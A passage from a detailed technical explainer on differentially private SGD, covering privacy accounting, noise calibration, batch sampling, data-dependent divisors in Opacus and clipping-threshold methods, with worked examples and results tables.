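Halving ε requires about twice the noise, and so does training four times as long at the same ε. This scaling applies only when ε is below a constant times q²T. When ε is large and σ is small, reducing the noise raises ε much faster.

### The Gaussian approximation and where it fails

A sum of many small independent losses is close to normally distributed. This suggests a shortcut: treat the whole training run as a single release with Gaussian noise. In Gaussian differential privacy, a guarantee of μ means that detecting a record is at least as hard as telling one draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, the approximation is

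μ = q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

In the example, q√T = 1 and e^(1/16) − 1 = 0.0645, so μ is about 0.25. Substituting μ for Δ/s in Balle and Wang's exact Gaussian condition gives ε = 0.94. Lowering the noise weakens privacy quickly because the term e^(1/σ²) − 1 grows from 0.06 at σ = 4 to 1.7 at σ = 1 and 54 at σ = 0.5.

The approximation becomes exact only in the limit of many steps that each reveal very little. In a finite run, the true loss has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and that tail determines ε when δ is small. Kulynych and colleagues warn that the formula can therefore overstate the run's privacy. Here the skew is slight, and correcting for it adds less than 0.01 to ε.

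With less noise, the error can be serious. For σ = 0.5, q = 0.001 and T = 1,000, or about one pass over the data, the formula gives μ = 0.23 and, at δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 0.85. Suppose an attacker divides each step's x by σ and declares the record present if any of the 1,000 values exceeds 6. The attacker declares it present with probability 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ if the record is in the data and 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ if it isn't. By the definition of differential privacy, ε must therefore be at least 3.1 at the same δ.

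### Rényi and numerical accountants

In 2017, Ilya Mironov turned the moments method into a privacy definition called Rényi differential privacy. The Rényi divergence of order λ + 1 is K(λ)/λ, so the accounting is essentially the same. An accountant adds up the divergences at each order and converts the total at the end. For whole-number orders, the divergence for a Poisson-sampled Gaussian step is a short sum, which makes these accountants fast and easy to check. The conversion loses some accuracy because it relies on Markov's inequality, which uses one moment at a time and so overestimates the tail.

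Numerical accountants work with the whole distribution of the privacy loss. They divide the possible losses into a fine grid, rounding so that any error overstates the privacy loss, then combine the distributions from all the training steps to find the smallest ε for any δ. Kulynych and colleagues treat such results as tight, because privacy audits in which the attacker may choose the entire training dataset come close to matching them.

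Better accounting can justify less noise for the same (ε, δ) guarantee. If the budget in the example were ε = 1.26, the moments accountant would require σ = 4, but a tight calculation would allow σ of about 3.1.

The search is normally quick. Kulynych and colleagues report that it takes about a minute on ordinary hardware for a run of 10,000 steps, using their own calculation of attack risk. It can take longer with other ways of drawing batches. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) studies random allocation, which uses each record once per pass at a randomly chosen step. One evaluation with a published numerical accountant took between 6.5 minutes and 7.1 hours on a single processor core, and a search needs several evaluations. A faster version finished the search in 5 to 11 minutes, but the resulting noise level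 was up to 4% higher than necessary.

### Choosing ε and δ

The mathematics determines the noise level for a given budget, but not the budget itself. According to Kulynych and colleagues, practitioners usually set δ somewhat below 1/n, typically between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, and choose ε between 2 and 10 by convention. The range for ε reflects the need to keep a model useful as much as the need to protect people.

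In its draft guidelines on differential privacy, NIST (2023) said that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. It considered the protection less clear for values between 1 and 20, where many deployments fall, and noted that values towards the top of that range do not always give meaningful protection. When NIST released the final version, co-author Gary Howarth said there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

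Because δ can hide a complete exposure, the draft also advised against designing methods directly around (ε, δ). It recommended using Rényi, Gaussian or the related zero-concentrated differential privacy instead, and converting to ε and δ for comparison. One such guarantee can correspond to many (ε, δ) pairs, such as ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰ in an example from the draft, so two models' values of ε are comparable only at the same δ.

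For these conversions, NIST suggested δ = 10⁻⁵ as reasonable in most cases. This exceeds 1/n for any dataset of more than 100,000 records, so it seems to break the usual rule. That is less worrying for DP-SGD, because Gaussian noise does not fail catastrophically. The draft also recommended publishing the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion with a different δ.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, go further and propose μ as the main figure to report. A single number makes models easier to compare, and μ accurately describes the privacy guarantees of many important training methods. Where it doesn't, they recommend publishing the full curve of ε against δ. Damien Desfontaines, on his blog *Ted is writing things*, likewise finds that Gaussian differential privacy fits DP-SGD very closely.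 A developer can avoid the error in the approximate formula by computing the full curve numerically and reporting a μ large enough to cover it.

### Calibrating to an attacker's success

People who choose ε often care about something more concrete, such as how often an attacker could correctly identify a member of the training data. The usual approach sets σ to achieve some ε and then translates ε into a limit on attacks, but this translation greatly understates the protection. In the running example, ε = 0.94 implies that an attacker who starts at even odds is right at most 72% of the time. Applying the Gaussian approximation directly to the attacker's test gives about 55%. The figures differ because ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ depends on very rare outcomes, which have little effect on the attacker's average accuracy.

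Kulynych and colleagues search for the smallest σ that meets a limit on attack success, without choosing ε first. To do this, they compute the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed members for each false-positive rate. For runs with q = 0.001 and T = 10,000, limiting the attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) in this way needed up to 3.5 times less noise than the usual method of choosing ε first.

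However, they advise against using advantage as the target because it allows more successful attacks at low false-positive rates, where an attacker can be confident about the few people it names. In a case they constructed with attack accuracy limited to 75%, an attack with a 10% false-positive rate could identify about 30 percentage points more members than under standard calibration. The increase is smaller for Gaussian noise.

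They recommend setting the noise to limit the share of members an attack can catch at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 1%. This reduced the noise by up to a factor of two. When they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy rose by as much as 18.3 percentage points at the same guaranteed limit on attacks.

These savings apply only when the requirement is the attack limit itself. A model trained with half the noise has a larger ε and is easier to attack than one trained with the full amount, but by the better calculation it still meets the stated target. Someone still has to choose that target, and Kulynych and colleagues leave open which error rates would satisfy data-protection law.

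The same approach covers other harms. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) derives one form of bound on the risks of identifying a person, inferring a sensitive attribute and reconstructing a record. Kulynych and co-author Jean Louis Raisaro discussed the results in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a June 2026 interview published by the European health-data project SYNTHIA. In one setting with Gaussian noise, the standard conversion gave a maximum risk of 99%, while their bound gave 26%.

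For random allocation, a formula can replace the search. With M steps per pass, E passes and a record equally likely to be in or out, Ertan and van Dijk proved that no membership inference attack on the final model can have an accuracy above

1/2 + (1/4)·√[(1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1].

With M = 100, E = 100 and σ = 4, the limit is 56.5%. Solving the formula for σ takes about a microsecond. An exact calculation for the worst case takes seconds and allowed 13% to 20% less noise in the main experiments, which raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. No accountant that uses only M, E and σ can justify less noise than this exact calculation gives, because the worst case occurs in some training runs.

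### How much noise is unavoidable

Better accounting cannot reduce the required noise indefinitely. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, a paper from January, proved a lower limit for one pass over shuffled data, in which each record appears in exactly one of M batches. Either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or some attack has an advantage of at least (1/2)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)). (They state the second condition in terms of "separation", which is the advantage divided by √2.) For M = 1,000, the threshold is σ = 0.27. With less noise than that, an attacker starting at even odds can be right at least 72% of the time.

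The proof uses the same kind of attack as in the example of the failed Gaussian approximation. The attacker has M noisy values, each rescaled to have standard deviation 1. If the record is present, one of them is shifted upwards by 1/σ. The largest of M values of pure noise typically doesn't exceed about √(2 ln M), so a shift greater than that tends to stand out. The attacker declares the record present if any value exceeds 1/σ. This detects a present record at least half the time and rarely gives a false alarm.

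Poisson sampling doesn't remove the limit. With q = 1/M, a record has roughly a 37% chance of never entering a batch during the pass, in which case the attacker can learn nothing about it. The attacker's guaranteed advantage therefore falls to about 63% of its value for shuffled data, but the threshold for σ stays the same.

The theorem applies to an attacker who sees every noisy update and knows each batch's size and the sum of all the other clipped gradients. It also requires the target's gradient to reach the clipping threshold. These worst-case assumptions are standard and underlie most reported values of ε. The theorem does not cover analyses that assume the attacker sees only the final model, and extending the limit to several passes remains an open problem.

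The threshold is too low to matter directly for a conventional budget, because a single-digit ε already requires more noise. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, the threshold is about 0.29, and at that noise level a separate accountant gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25 passes. The theorem matters more for training at scale, because the threshold falls so slowly, from 0.24 for 5,000 steps to 0.17 for 23 million, that a bigger dataset cannot make the noise negligible.

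Ertan and van Dijk also measured accuracy at the threshold. A ResNet-18 image classifier trained for 25 passes with batches of 128 reached 43.4%, compared with 82.2% without privacy. They tuned the learning rate and other optimiser settings without noise and reused them for the private runs, so the drop probably overstates the unavoidable loss from noise. With batches of 512, the threshold was slightly higher, at 0.33, but the private model reached 61.9% because the noise was averaged over more examples.

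## Drawing and averaging batches so that the privacy calculation holds

An accountant models a particular way of drawing batches and averaging their gradients. If the training code does either one differently, the reported ε can be wrong even when the clipping and the noise are correct.

### Shuffled batches with Poisson accounting

The privacy calculation usually assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each batch independently with probability q, so batch sizes vary. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into equal batches and uses every record once per pass. Abadi and colleagues shuffled for efficiency in 2016 but assumed independent draws to simplify the analysis. The practice persists partly because it lets developers add privacy to an existing training pipeline without redesigning it, as *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes.

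*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far the two methods differ. The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ for one pass of 10,000 steps. The fixed-order value for σ = 1.3 comes from Balle and Wang's exact Gaussian condition.

| How the code forms batches | ε at σ = 0.5 | ε at σ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | below 1.96 | below 0.031 |
| Shuffling | above 10.994 | above 0.26 |
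| Fixed order, no shuffling | about 10.997 | about 3.6 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling gives almost no more protection than leaving the data in a fixed order. A developer who shuffled the data but computed ε as if the batches were Poisson-sampled would report ε < 2 when the true ε is about 11.

Shuffling leaks more because the batches have a fixed size. Suppose each batch has four records, the target's clipped gradient is +1 and everyone else's is −1. A batch without the target sums to −4. The target's batch sums to −2, or to −3 if a blank has replaced the target. When the noise is small, the attacker can therefore find that batch and test it alone, as if nobody had shuffled the data. Under Poisson sampling, the other records' positions reveal nothing about which batches include the target. An attacker who subtracts the other records' gradients finds only noise in every batch without the target.

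Poisson sampling loses its advantage at very large ε, where it can give a weaker guarantee than even batches taken in a fixed order. Because each record is drawn independently at each step, it occasionally enters many batches, and those rare runs reveal a lot about it.

For a model already trained on shuffled batches, the fixed-order calculation gives a valid upper limit on ε, because shuffling never weakens the guarantee. Under this calculation, E passes are equivalent to a single Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ/√E. In the earlier example, with 100 passes, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that multiplier is 0.4 and ε is about 13.2, whereas the Poisson calculations gave about 1. The true value may be much lower than 13.2. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) derived lower limits on ε for several shuffled passes but left a tight upper limit as an open problem.

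Some data loaders do not shuffle fully. TensorFlow's standard shuffle picks records at random from a buffer and refills it with the next record in the dataset. If the buffer is smaller than the dataset, records near the end cannot appear early, so a privacy analysis that assumes full shuffling does not apply.

### Poisson sampling with fixed-size batches

Poisson sampling is awkward to implement because batch sizes vary. JAX recompiles its program whenever the input shape changes, and Google's TPU chips accept only fixed shapes. Fetching random records is also slow when the dataset does not fit in memory.

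Chua and colleagues solve the first problem by setting a maximum batch size, B_max. If a batch comes out larger, the code keeps B_max of its records. If it comes out smaller, the code fills the gap with dummy examples of zero weight. To handle large datasets, each record draws the list of batches it will join, and a distributed job then groups the records by batch before training. Cutting off oversized batches departs slightly from true Poisson sampling, and the analysis covers this by adding to δ at most

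T · (1 + e^ε) · P(batch size > B_max).

With an average batch of 1,024, 10,000 steps and ε = 2, capping batches at 1,280 adds about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to δ. Setting the maximum 25% above the average therefore makes the effect on privacy negligible, though padding batches to that size takes some extra computation.

They tested the method on predicting ad clicks, with about 46 million examples and ε = 5. At the same noise level, Poisson sampling and shuffling gave similar accuracy. When each method used the noise its own accounting required, Poisson sampling did better, even though the shuffled runs used an optimistically low noise level. Shuffling did slightly better only at high ε.

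Without noise, Poisson sampling did worse than shuffling. One likely reason is that it never draws some examples, but their share falls from 37% after one pass, as noted earlier, to 0.7% after five. At the noise levels private training needs, missing these examples had little visible effect.

### Assigning each record to one random batch

Balls-and-bins sampling combines the coverage of shuffling with privacy close to that of Poisson sampling. In each pass, every record goes to one of the M batches, chosen uniformly and independently of the other records. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows that code which already shuffles only needs to cut the shuffled data into batches of random rather than equal sizes. For 12 records and three batches, the code draws the first size from a binomial distribution with 12 trials and probability 1/3, and gets, say,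 5. It draws the second size from a binomial distribution with 7 trials, one for each remaining record, and probability 1/2, and gets, say, 3. The last 4 records form the third batch.

This method is at least as private as shuffling at every ε. It is more private than Poisson sampling at large ε, but neither of those two is more private at every ε. In experiments with σ between 0.1 and 0.4, all three methods gave similar accuracy.

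The accounting is harder because a record's presence in one batch rules out the others, so the steps of a pass are not independent. If x₁ to x_M are the attacker's noisy values for one pass, each in units of C, the privacy loss is

L = ln[(1/M) · Σ e^(xₜ/σ²)] − 1/(2σ²).

Chua and colleagues estimated δ by simulating many draws of L, which gives an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence (99.9% in their comparisons). This limit was below the δ of Poisson sampling except in some cases where the Poisson value was under 10⁻⁷, which is too small for the simulation to estimate well.

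Random allocation is the general version, in which each record appears in exactly k of t steps. Feldman and Shenfeld proved that it is at least as private as Poisson sampling at a rate only slightly above k/t. For the case where each record appears in one batch per pass, Ertan and van Dijk showed that the guarantee approaches the same Gaussian limit as Poisson sampling when the steps per pass and the number of passes grow in proportion.

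These results don't make the two methods interchangeable. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) notes that one favourable comparison covered only δ up to 4 × 10⁻⁵, and investigates where random allocation stops being at least as private. A developer who uses random allocation should run an accountant written for it, or use the formula described earlier if the goal is to limit attack accuracy. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) extends the accounting to truncated batches, including cases where an observer can see batch counts.

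### When the divisor depends on the data

Privacy accounting covers the noisy sum of gradients but ignores the later division by a batch size. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) showed that this can understate the leakage if the divisor depends on the private data. Dividing by a different number changes the scale of the noise, which can reveal whether a record is present.

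Suppose a dataset has four records, its neighbour has five, and every record enters every batch. For simplicity, suppose also that all the clipped gradients are zero, so the fifth record adds nothing to the sum. With σ = 10 and C = 0.1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1. If the code divides the sum by the number of records, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.25 for four records and 0.20 for five.

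With one parameter, an attacker sees one noisy number and can hardly tell the two cases apart. An attacker who sees 100 parameters has 100 independent draws and can estimate their standard deviation to within about 7%, which is enough to identify the right dataset about 94% of the time in one step. The upper bound from the usual calculation for σ = 10 is 52%.

For a dataset of n records, adding one changes the noise scale by a fraction of about 1/n. A model with p parameters lets the attacker measure that scale with a relative error of about 1/√(2p), or 1/√(2pT) over T steps. The difference between the two datasets, in standard errors, is therefore roughly

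√(2pT) / n.

For 60,000 records and 1.5 million parameters, this is 0.03 after one step, 0.41 after 200 and 2.9 after 10,000. An attacker who can subtract the clipped gradients would be right about 51%, 58% and 93% of the time, respectively, from the noise scale alone. A larger dataset makes the attack harder, while more parameters or steps make it easier. Wang and colleagues proved that for any fixed dataset size, the guarantee they derive for this kind of averaging shrinks to nothing as the number of parameters grows.

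Dividing by the actual size of each batch causes a different leak. If the attacker knows which other records are in the batch, they can tell from the divisor whether the target is in it too. The change is also easier to detect, because adding one record to a batch of 128 changes the divisor by 1 part in 128, however large the dataset is.

### The review of Opacus

Wang and colleagues examined versions 0.9.0 to 1.5.4 of Opacus. The table shows the divisor that Opacus used by default with Poisson sampling. (The paper's introduction dates the rounding to version 1.5, but its detailed list and its experiments place it at 1.0.)

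| Opacus version | Divisor |
|---|---|
| 0.12–0.13 | Actual batch size |
| 0.14–0.15 | Expected batch size, nq |
| 1.0–1.5.4 | nq, rounded down to a whole number |

Rounding usually removes the problem. With q = 0.005, adding one record leaves the rounded divisor unchanged for 199 dataset sizes out of 200. But when the dataset grows from 140,199 to 140,200 records, the divisor rises from 700 to 701. The noise scale then changes by 1 part in 700 instead of 1 part in 140,200. For a model with about 1.5 million parameters, that change is roughly 2.5 standard errors in a single step.

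Wang and colleagues also attacked the training steps of four published methods: DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage. They used datasets of four and five images, σ = 10 and 10,000 trials per result. For the three methods built on Opacus, they used version 0.15.0 to match the published descriptions, although the released code used other versions. All four methods leaked more than their stated per-step guarantees allow. In a separate test on datasets of three and four images, DP-FETA with the rounded divisor also leaked more than its guarantee allows.

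These attacks covered single steps on tiny datasets, with settings chosen to make the discrepancy large. The computation they require grows quickly with dataset size, so the evidence for realistic sizes is theoretical. On 60,000 images, the calculated per-step guarantees were still noticeably weaker than claimed for the three methods that divide by the expected size. For DPSUR, which divides by the actual size, the calculated limit remained close to the claim. These calculations generally assume an attacker who knows which records are in each batch, so a weaker guarantee does not prove that a real run leaks more than claimed. Wang and colleagues likewise say that a faulty per-step guarantee leaves the total ε without a valid proof but does not show that the true value is higher.

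An earlier audit by Cebere and colleagues measured an ε of about 2.5 in Opacus, where the accountant gave 1.2. The gap appeared on small datasets, but the audit found the accounting tight on large ones.

### A fixed divisor costs nothing

The remedy is to divide by a constant chosen without looking at the data. The division is the same for both neighbouring datasets, so it is post-processing and leaves ε and δ unchanged. The constant doesn't have to match the average batch size exactly. In plain gradient descent, dividing by 1,000 when the average batch has 1,024 records has the same effect as raising the learning rate by 2.4%. In Opacus 1.5.4, setting the loss reduction to "sum" skips the division, and the developer can divide the learning rate by the constant instead.

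Whether nq counts as a constant depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets. If neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, n is private and nq depends on it. If a blank replaces the record, both datasets have the same n, and dividing by nq is safe. In their version of random allocation, Ertan and van Dijk pad the dataset with blank records up to a public size, divide by the average batch size calculated from that size, and take a noisy step even when a batch contains no real records. Dividing by the actual batch size is unsafe under either definition, because it can reveal who was in the batch.

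### Checklist

- Match the accountant to the code that draws the batches. If the code shuffles, use the fixed-order calculation with σ/√E.
- If the code truncates Poisson batches, add the truncation term to δ.
- Fix the divisor, the sampling rate and the number of steps before training, without using a private dataset size.
- Add noise and update the model at every step, including steps with an empty batch.
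- Keep actual batch sizes and the list of records in each batch out of anything released.
- State how neighbouring datasets differ and whether the dataset's size is public.

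## Choosing the clipping threshold

The clipping threshold C affects accuracy but not ε. The noise is proportional to C, so lowering C reduces it, but a C small enough to shorten the long gradients distorts the average that training follows. Abadi and colleagues warned that under a small threshold the average clipped gradient may point in a very different direction from the true gradient.

It can even point the opposite way. Suppose a model has one parameter and four examples with gradients 10, −1, −1 and −1, and σ = 1.

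| C | Clipped gradients | Average | Noise in the average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, −1, −1, −1 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5, −1, −1, −1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

At C = 1 the three short gradients outweigh the long one, and the parameter moves the wrong way. Increasing the batch to 4,000 examples in the same proportions reduces the noise at C = 1 to 0.00025, but the average clipped gradient is still −0.5. At C = 10 the noise would be 0.0025, so the higher threshold is clearly better for the large batch.

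### When clipped training still converges

If C is at least as large as the length of every gradient, clipping changes nothing and the usual theory of noisy gradient descent applies. If the loss is Lipschitz, a developer can ensure this by setting C to the known limit on gradient length. Neural networks lack such a limit, so theoretical results for them depend on further assumptions.

*DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the average squared length of the true gradient during training, which should approach zero if training converges. One part of the bound shrinks as the dataset grows, roughly as √(p·ln(1/δ))/(nε) for p parameters and n records. Another part does not shrink and equals rG², where G is an upper limit on gradient length and r is the fraction of gradients that clipping shortens. In the row for C = 3 above, for example, the clipped average is zero, so training stalls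 although the true gradient is 1.75.

*Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved a more favourable result for a method that scales all gradients to nearly the same length. If the individual gradients are distributed symmetrically around the true gradient, the true gradient shrinks to zero at the same asymptotic rate as in ordinary training. Theorists often assume this symmetry for non-private training too. The four gradients in the table violate it, as would any dataset in which a few hard examples have much longer gradients than the rest.

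### A fixed threshold

Abadi and colleagues recommended setting the threshold to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. The median adjusts to the scale of the model and leaves about half the gradients unchanged. They used thresholds of 4 for each layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 3 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave no private way to compute the median, so a developer has to measure it on similar public data or use part of the privacy budget to compute it.

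Later work moved to much smaller thresholds. Bu and colleagues point out that the best private results for several language models came from training with C = 0.1. In one text-generation experiment with GPT-2, every gradient exceeded the threshold at every step. C then acts as a second learning rate, because halving it halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, and doubling the learning rate η cancels the change.

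Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with six thresholds and six learning rates. For each threshold, the table shows accuracy at one learning rate and at the best of the six.

| C | Accuracy at η = 0.02 | Best accuracy | Best η | η × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 53.8% | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 51.8% | 54.1% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 54.2% | 54.2% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
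| 0.5 | 50.9% | 54.2% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 53.5% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

At a learning rate of η = 0.02, the choice of C changes accuracy by up to 6.7 points, but when the learning rate is retuned, a 32-fold range of thresholds changes it by only 0.7. Much of the apparent sensitivity to C therefore comes from the learning rate. The same coupling probably explains a result that Bu and colleagues reproduced on ImageNet, where doubling C cut accuracy from 45% to 31% and quadrupling it cut accuracy to 0.1%. With Adam, which divides each step by a running measure of gradient size, a small C cancels out almost entirely.

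These results favour fixing a small C in advance and tuning only the learning rate. Choosing the threshold then uses none of the privacy budget, although tuning runs on private data still use some. The main objection is the bias shown in the first table, which retuning cannot remove.

### Tracking a quantile

Gradient lengths change during training, so a fixed threshold that works well at first can work poorly later. The threshold C can change at every step without affecting ε, provided that the noise changes in proportion to C and the code chooses C using only outputs that are already private.

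Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, adjust C to follow the median. They protect users, so they clip each user's whole update. Each user also reports one bit, which records whether the update was within C. The server adds noise to the count, estimates the fraction b that fell within the threshold, and sets

C ← C · exp(−0.2·(b − 0.5)).

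If 80% of the updates were within C, the threshold falls by about 6%. If none were, it rises by about 10%, so a threshold that starts ten times too low reaches the right level in roughly 25 rounds. The noisy count uses some of the privacy budget, but with 100 users per round and an overall noise multiplier of 1, the updates need only 0.5% more noise to compensate.

Andrew and colleagues compared this method with the best of five fixed thresholds on six tasks. On five, the median did about as well or slightly better. On the sixth, built from Stack Overflow data, it scored 51.5, against 56.1 for the best fixed threshold. That threshold was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have widened the gap. They gave no error bars, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 on the other tasks mean little. The noise multipliers in these runs were at most 0.1, too low for useful privacy with 100 users per round.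 They expect similar accuracy at ε = 5 with a million users and much larger rounds.

Quantiles can also be used to set a separate threshold for each layer, which helps when some layers have much longer gradients than others. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* found that adaptive thresholds per layer removed the accuracy loss that fixed ones caused. For K layers, estimating the quantiles uses a fraction Kσ²/(4σ_b²) of the Rényi privacy budget, where σ_b is the noise on each count. With 100 layers, σ = 1 and σ_b = 50, this fraction is 1%.

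The larger drawback of separate thresholds is the higher sensitivity noted earlier. Using the same σ for each of L layers gives only the privacy guarantee that σ/√L would give with a single threshold. In *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues set the thresholds from public data, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. However, their experiments used σ = 0.01875, which they acknowledge gives weak privacy.

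### Automatic clipping

Bu and colleagues remove C altogether. Their automatic clipping replaces each gradient g with

g / (‖g‖ + 0.01),

which is always shorter than 1. The sensitivity is therefore 1 and the privacy cost is the same as for ordinary clipping. Searching over learning rates alone cut their tuning cost to about a fifth, and they report accuracy that matched or beat earlier methods on language and image tasks.

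The constant 0.01 preserves some information about length. Suppose half the gradients are 6 and half are −4, so the true average is 1. Scaling every gradient to length exactly 1 gives an average of zero, and training stops. With the constant, the average is about 0.0004, which is tiny but has the right sign. The constant does not correct the sign for the asymmetric batch of 10, −1, −1 and −1, whose average stays close to −0.5.

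*Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) objects that this scaling gives short gradients too much weight. It enlarges a gradient of length 0.1 about ninefold and shrinks one of length 10 to a tenth of its length. But in a later comparison on CIFAR-10 at ε ≈ 8, the paper's alternative scored 59.49 ± 0.47% and automatic clipping 59.23 ± 0.32%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

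### Estimating the distribution of gradients

DC-SGD, the method of Wei and colleagues, releases a noisy histogram of gradient lengths at each step. With an overall noise multiplier of 1 and their usual histogram noise, the gradients need 2% more noise. One version sets C at a chosen percentile. The other needs no tuning and picks the C that minimises

σ²C²p/B² + the average of max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − C)².

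The first term measures the noise in the average, and the second measures how much clipping shortens each gradient. For the batch of 10, −1, −1 and −1, with one parameter and exact lengths, the minimum is at C = 8, which preserves the direction of the average. With 100 parameters, the noise would be greater and the minimum would fall to about 0.45, which reverses that direction. The formula includes the error in each gradient but not whether those errors cancel in the average.

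Three other methods estimate what they need from noisy gradients or model weights that are already private, so they add no privacy cost.

GeoClip, by Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues (2025), estimates how much gradients vary in each direction. It converts gradients to coordinates that match this variation, clips them and adds noise, then converts the result back. Suppose the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in the other. For the same limit on the probability of clipping, GeoClip's total noise variance is proportional to (10 + 1)² = 121, compared with 2 × (100 + 1) = 202 for a threshold that treats both directions alike. The full method stores p² numbers for p trained parameters, which limits it to small models. The main experiments trained between 11 and 510 parameters, and an approximate version trained 2,570.

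*DP-MacAdam* (Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut, 2026) builds on AdaClip, a 2019 method that rescales each gradient coordinate separately. DP-MacAdam uses one set of running estimates for both clipping and an Adam-style update. This removes the clipping threshold C but requires limits on the estimated variances, and the paper uses very different limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

*When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) introduces WW-DP-SGD, which periodically computes the singular values of one weight matrix and fits an exponent to the largest ones. It then raises or lowers C to move that exponent towards 4, a target based on experience with other networks. As published, the algorithm divides by the actual batch size and skips empty batches. Both steps depend on the private data, so the claim of no added privacy loss holds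 only if an implementation corrects them.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs. None of these figures charges tuning to the privacy budget.

| Method and test | ε | New method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-SGD without tuning, CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 2 | 44.07 ± 0.59 | DP-SGD: 43.72 ± 0.40 |
| DC-SGD without tuning, SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-34 | 4 | 81.67 ± 0.34 | DP-SGD: 79.70 ± 0.47 |
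| DC-SGD without tuning, MNIST | 4 | 94.65 ± 0.16 | DP-SGD: 95.95 ± 0.11 |
| GeoClip, breast cancer data | 0.67 | 87.87 ± 3.32 | AdaClip: 84.90 ± 5.91 |
| GeoClip, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), last layer only | 1 | 73.09 ± 0.63 | Median threshold: 72.09 ± 1.12 |
| DP-MacAdam, CIFAR-10 | 2.45 | 55.57 ± 0.31 | DP-Adam: 54.59 ± 0.2 |
| DP-MacAdam, CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 48.49 ± 0.4 | DP-Adam: 49.92 ± 0.2 |
| WW-DP-SGD, CIFAR-10 | ≈ 8 | 59.57 ± 0.59 | Automatic clipping: 59.23 ± 0.32 |

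The differences for DC-SGD on CIFAR-10 and for WW-DP-SGD are within the variation between runs, as are both GeoClip differences. GeoClip's lead over plain DP-SGD was larger, at about 10 points on the cancer data and 3 on Fashion-MNIST. A difference smaller than the standard deviation can still reflect a real average improvement, especially over the 20 runs on the cancer data, but a developer who trains only once cannot count on it.

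Wei and colleagues also report a gain of 10.62 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, but only when the privacy loss from tuning counts against the budget. DP-SGD then has to split ε = 2 among all its trial runs, while DC-SGD uses all of it on one run. The result is a good reason to avoid tuning on private data, but a developer who tunes on public data should expect the much smaller difference in the table. The gains on SVHN, of 0.8 to 2.0 points with Adam, remain even when the privacy loss from tuning is not counted.

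DP-MacAdam outperforms DP-Adam, which applies Adam to clipped and noisy gradients, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.3 to 1.2 points in most CIFAR-10 settings. The comparison may overstate its advantage because the competing methods used an untuned threshold of 1. Partohaghighi and colleagues report gains of one to three points over DP-SGD on five image datasets but do not give ε for these results. On income data at ε ≈ 8, WW-DP-SGD had an AUC of 0.852 ± 0.005, compared with 0.834 ± 0.010 for DP-SGD.

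### Why small groups can lose more

A model usually learns common patterns first, so the gradients of examples from a small group may stay long after the others have become short. Clipping then removes most of the group's influence. Suppose 950 examples have gradients of length 0.1 and 50 examples from a small group have gradients of length 5. Without clipping, the small group accounts for 72% of the total length. With a threshold of C = 1 its share is 34%, and with C = 0.1 it is 5%, the same as its share of the data.

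This example also shows a risk of adaptive methods. A threshold that follows the median would fall to 0.1 as the majority's gradients shrink, and automatic clipping gives almost the same result. A fixed C of 1 would let the small group gain influence as the model learned the majority's examples, and a lower limit on an adaptive threshold would preserve some of that effect.

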